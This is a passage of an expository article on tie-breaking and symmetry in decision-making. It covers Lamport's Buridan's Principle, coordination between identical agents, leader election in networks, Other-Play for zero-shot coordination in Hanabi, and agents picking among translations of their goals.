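Any other arbitrary method would work just as well for the agent. Most software already has one, because it stores the possible actions in a list and can take the first of those tied for best. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that random devices also have a psychological benefit for people. They may have a moral advantage when someone has to share things out, as when the helper has one apple for two duplicates. But the blog post *Decision-Time for the Donkey* questions Rescher's claim that random selection is entirely fair, pointing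 out that people often complain about their luck afterwards.

### Lamport's argument

Neither option is worse than the other, but picking one may take time. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no continuous mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input can vary continuously. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 and the ass starts at position *x* between them. Let A(*x*) be its position after some fixed time. If it starts at a bale, it stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, it must also take values between 0 and 1, so however long we wait, there is a range of starting positions from which the ass has not reached either bale.

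The argument applies whenever a small change in the input should change the decision, even if the ass isn't indifferent and nothing is symmetric. Lamport's main example is a driver at a railway crossing who has to decide whether he can cross before a train arrives. Telling the driver to stop if undecided doesn't solve the problem, because he then has to decide whether he is undecided. Random vibrations don't solve it either. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but they are as likely to keep a falling ball up as to knock a balanced one down.

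The danger is usually tiny. Suppose the bales are 2 metres apart, and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If the ass starts 1 millimetre from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in about 10 seconds, and if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre away, it takes about 20. For a random starting position, each extra second halves the chance that the ass has not reached a bale. After a minute, the chance is about one in 10¹⁸.

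Engineers use the same fact when they design computers. Before each instruction, a computer has to decide whether another device has signalled it. If the signal is just arriving, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, which different circuits may read differently. Allowing a little more time for the decision makes such errors extremely rare. The problem doesn't arise when a program compares two numbers already in memory, because their values are discrete. An agent that runs on a computer can therefore break an exact tie immediately, but its sensors may still take time to settle.

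Lamport's conclusion depends on continuity, which he says physicists have generally required of a meaningful theory. He believes the conclusion still holds under quantum mechanics but admits he has no general proof. He also considers it an open question whether this kind of indecision has caused any accidents at railway crossings.

### Two identical agents

Picking can fail when two agents have to coordinate. Suppose two identical agents stand in a corridor with doors to rooms A and B, and they want to enter different rooms. Because they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they enter the same room, and they will do so every time they come out and try again.

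If each agent tosses a fair coin instead, they enter different rooms in two of the four equally likely results, so they succeed half the time. If they repeat this until they succeed, it takes two rounds on average, and the chance of ten failures in a row is less than 0.1%. A biased coin would be worse, because if each agent chooses A with probability *p*, they succeed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 1/2. The coins must also be independent. If someone copies a software agent along with the starting value of its random number generator, both copies will get the same sequence of "random" tosses.

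Identical deterministic agents can succeed if the result they want is symmetric. Suppose they start in opposite rooms of the ring, 0 and 2, and want to move to different rooms. If both step clockwise, they reach rooms 1 and 3. A half-turn of the ring swaps both the agents and these rooms, so it leaves the result unchanged. Two people walking towards each other can likewise pass safely if both keep left. In the corridor, swapping the agents does not swap the rooms, so the swap changes every successful result.

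Computer scientists study the same problem in networks. In leader election, exactly one computer must declare itself the leader. Aspnes's *Leader election* describes Dana Angluin's 1980 result that no deterministic method can elect a leader in a ring of computers that start without distinct identities. Another set of lecture notes, *Leader Election*, gives a proof for computers that work in step. They all start in the same state, send and receive the same messages, and do the same calculation, so their states still match after each round, and if one declares itself leader, they all do. This is true even if each computer is given the total number of computers. A star-shaped network is different, because the computer in the centre has more connections than the others and can become the leader.

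Random choices also solve this problem. Suppose four computers in a ring each volunteer with probability 1/4 and pass the results round. The chance that exactly one volunteers is 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³, or about 42%. If they repeat this until exactly one volunteers, they need about 2.4 rounds on average.

Sometimes the order of events alone breaks the symmetry. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II* describes a game with a symmetry that swaps its two players. If everyone knows that one of them moves first, the symmetry disappears. According to the paper, this can be expected to affect which of two outcomes the players reach.

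### Solutions that don't depend on labels

Two agents that want to enter the *same* room can both follow the rule "enter room A", but this works only if they use the same names for the rooms. If each agent named the rooms at random before they met, the rule may send them to different rooms.

| Task | Both follow "enter room A" | Both toss fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| Enter different rooms, with shared names | Never succeed | Succeed half the time |
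| Enter the same room, with shared names | Always succeed | Succeed half the time |
| Enter the same room, with separate names | Succeed half the time | Succeed half the time |

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten required that the solution of a game not depend on how we label its players and actions. As with de Blanc's requirement about labels, this implies that options exchanged by a symmetry must have equal probability. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics adopt this as an axiom. They imagine that each player consults a different adviser, and require the advisers to treat symmetric strategies equally.

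*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a game in which two players earn 12 points if they both name the same colour out of three. Suppose they earn nothing if they name different colours. Players who treat the three colours alike match a third of the time, so they earn 4 points on average. Suppose we add a fourth colour that earns 9 points if both name it. They should both name the fourth colour, because they can identify it by its different reward without relying on a label. An agent that considered only the highest possible reward would overlook it.

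### Other-Play and later work

In 2020, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* applied this idea to artificial agents that had to cooperate with partners they had not trained with. It tested the method on a simple game in which players must pull the same lever, and on the card game Hanabi, where players build a stack of cards in each of five colours. Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on a limited supply of hints such as "these cards are blue". A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three serious mistakes can score 0.

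The usual training method at the time was self-play, in which a team of agents practises together. Self-play can produce excellent teams that rely on arbitrary conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that a hint of "blue" might come to mean "play your first card from the left". Another team might use "red" for the same message. Each team would do well on its own, but players from different teams would misunderstand each other.

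Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so each of the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours is a symmetry. Other-Play trains an agent to do well with a partner that follows the same policy with the colours rearranged. If J(π, π′) is the average score when one player follows policy π and the other follows π′, the agent tries to maximise the average of

J(π, φπ)

over all rearrangements φ. Only 24 of the 120 rearrangements leave blue where it is, so a secret meaning for "blue" would usually fail in training. A convention such as "play the card I have just pointed out" works for every colour. According to Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Other-Play improved cooperation both between independently trained agents and with people.

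Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to compute. Cui and colleagues avoid needing this list by using k-level reasoning, in which each level of agent learns to play well with the level below. This works because the levels build on a common starting point. The researchers trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods, including when the partner was a program that imitated human play.

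*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the symmetry into the agent instead, so that rearranging the colours it sees rearranges its actions in the same way. The paper also tests this change on already trained agents.

*Expected Return Symmetries* replaces the colour rearrangements with learned, reward-preserving transformations. Policies trained with 11 of these transformations had an average Other-Play score of 23.59, and applying one of the transformations to such a policy reduced this only to 23.34. These scores measure how well a policy plays with transformed copies of itself, not how well independently trained agents would play together.

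*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. It changes a small version of Hanabi that had only one best policy so that the game has two equally good mirror-image conventions and a safe option that doesn't require a convention. Suppose a shared convention earns 10 points and mismatched conventions earn nothing. Two agents that pick conventions at random will average 5 points, so they should both take the safe option if it is worth more than 5.

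### Picking a translation

An agent with several rival translations of its goal could pick one arbitrarily, as a shopper picks one of several equally good soup cans, but its pick would determine which outcomes it treats as good. If the agent on the ring gives the four translations of "be in room 0" equal weight, it should not use any energy to move, but if it picks "be in *c*", it will use energy to reach *c*.

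When several agents pick separately, they may also end up with different goals. Suppose two agents both want to meet in room 0, and each adopts a new model and picks one of the four translations at random. They pick the same room only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they wait for each other in different rooms. With five agents, the chance that all pick the same room is 1 in 256.

A similar failure could affect two factories, one making screws and the other nuts, that have lost their standard of handedness. If each picks a translation of "right-handed" by tossing a coin, half the time the screws won't fit the nuts. Neither factory would detect the problem by checking its own products against its own goal.

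A shared tie-breaking rule, such as "pick the first translation on the list", works if the agents have identical copies of the new model. But if they learned their models separately, they may still pick different translations, because the first on one agent's list may be the third on another's.

The agents need a shared reference point. One of them could pick a room and leave a lamp there, and the others could then translate "room 0" as "the room with the lamp". If they are identical and all try to place a lamp at once, they first have to elect a leader, and Angluin's result implies that they may need to toss coins to do it.
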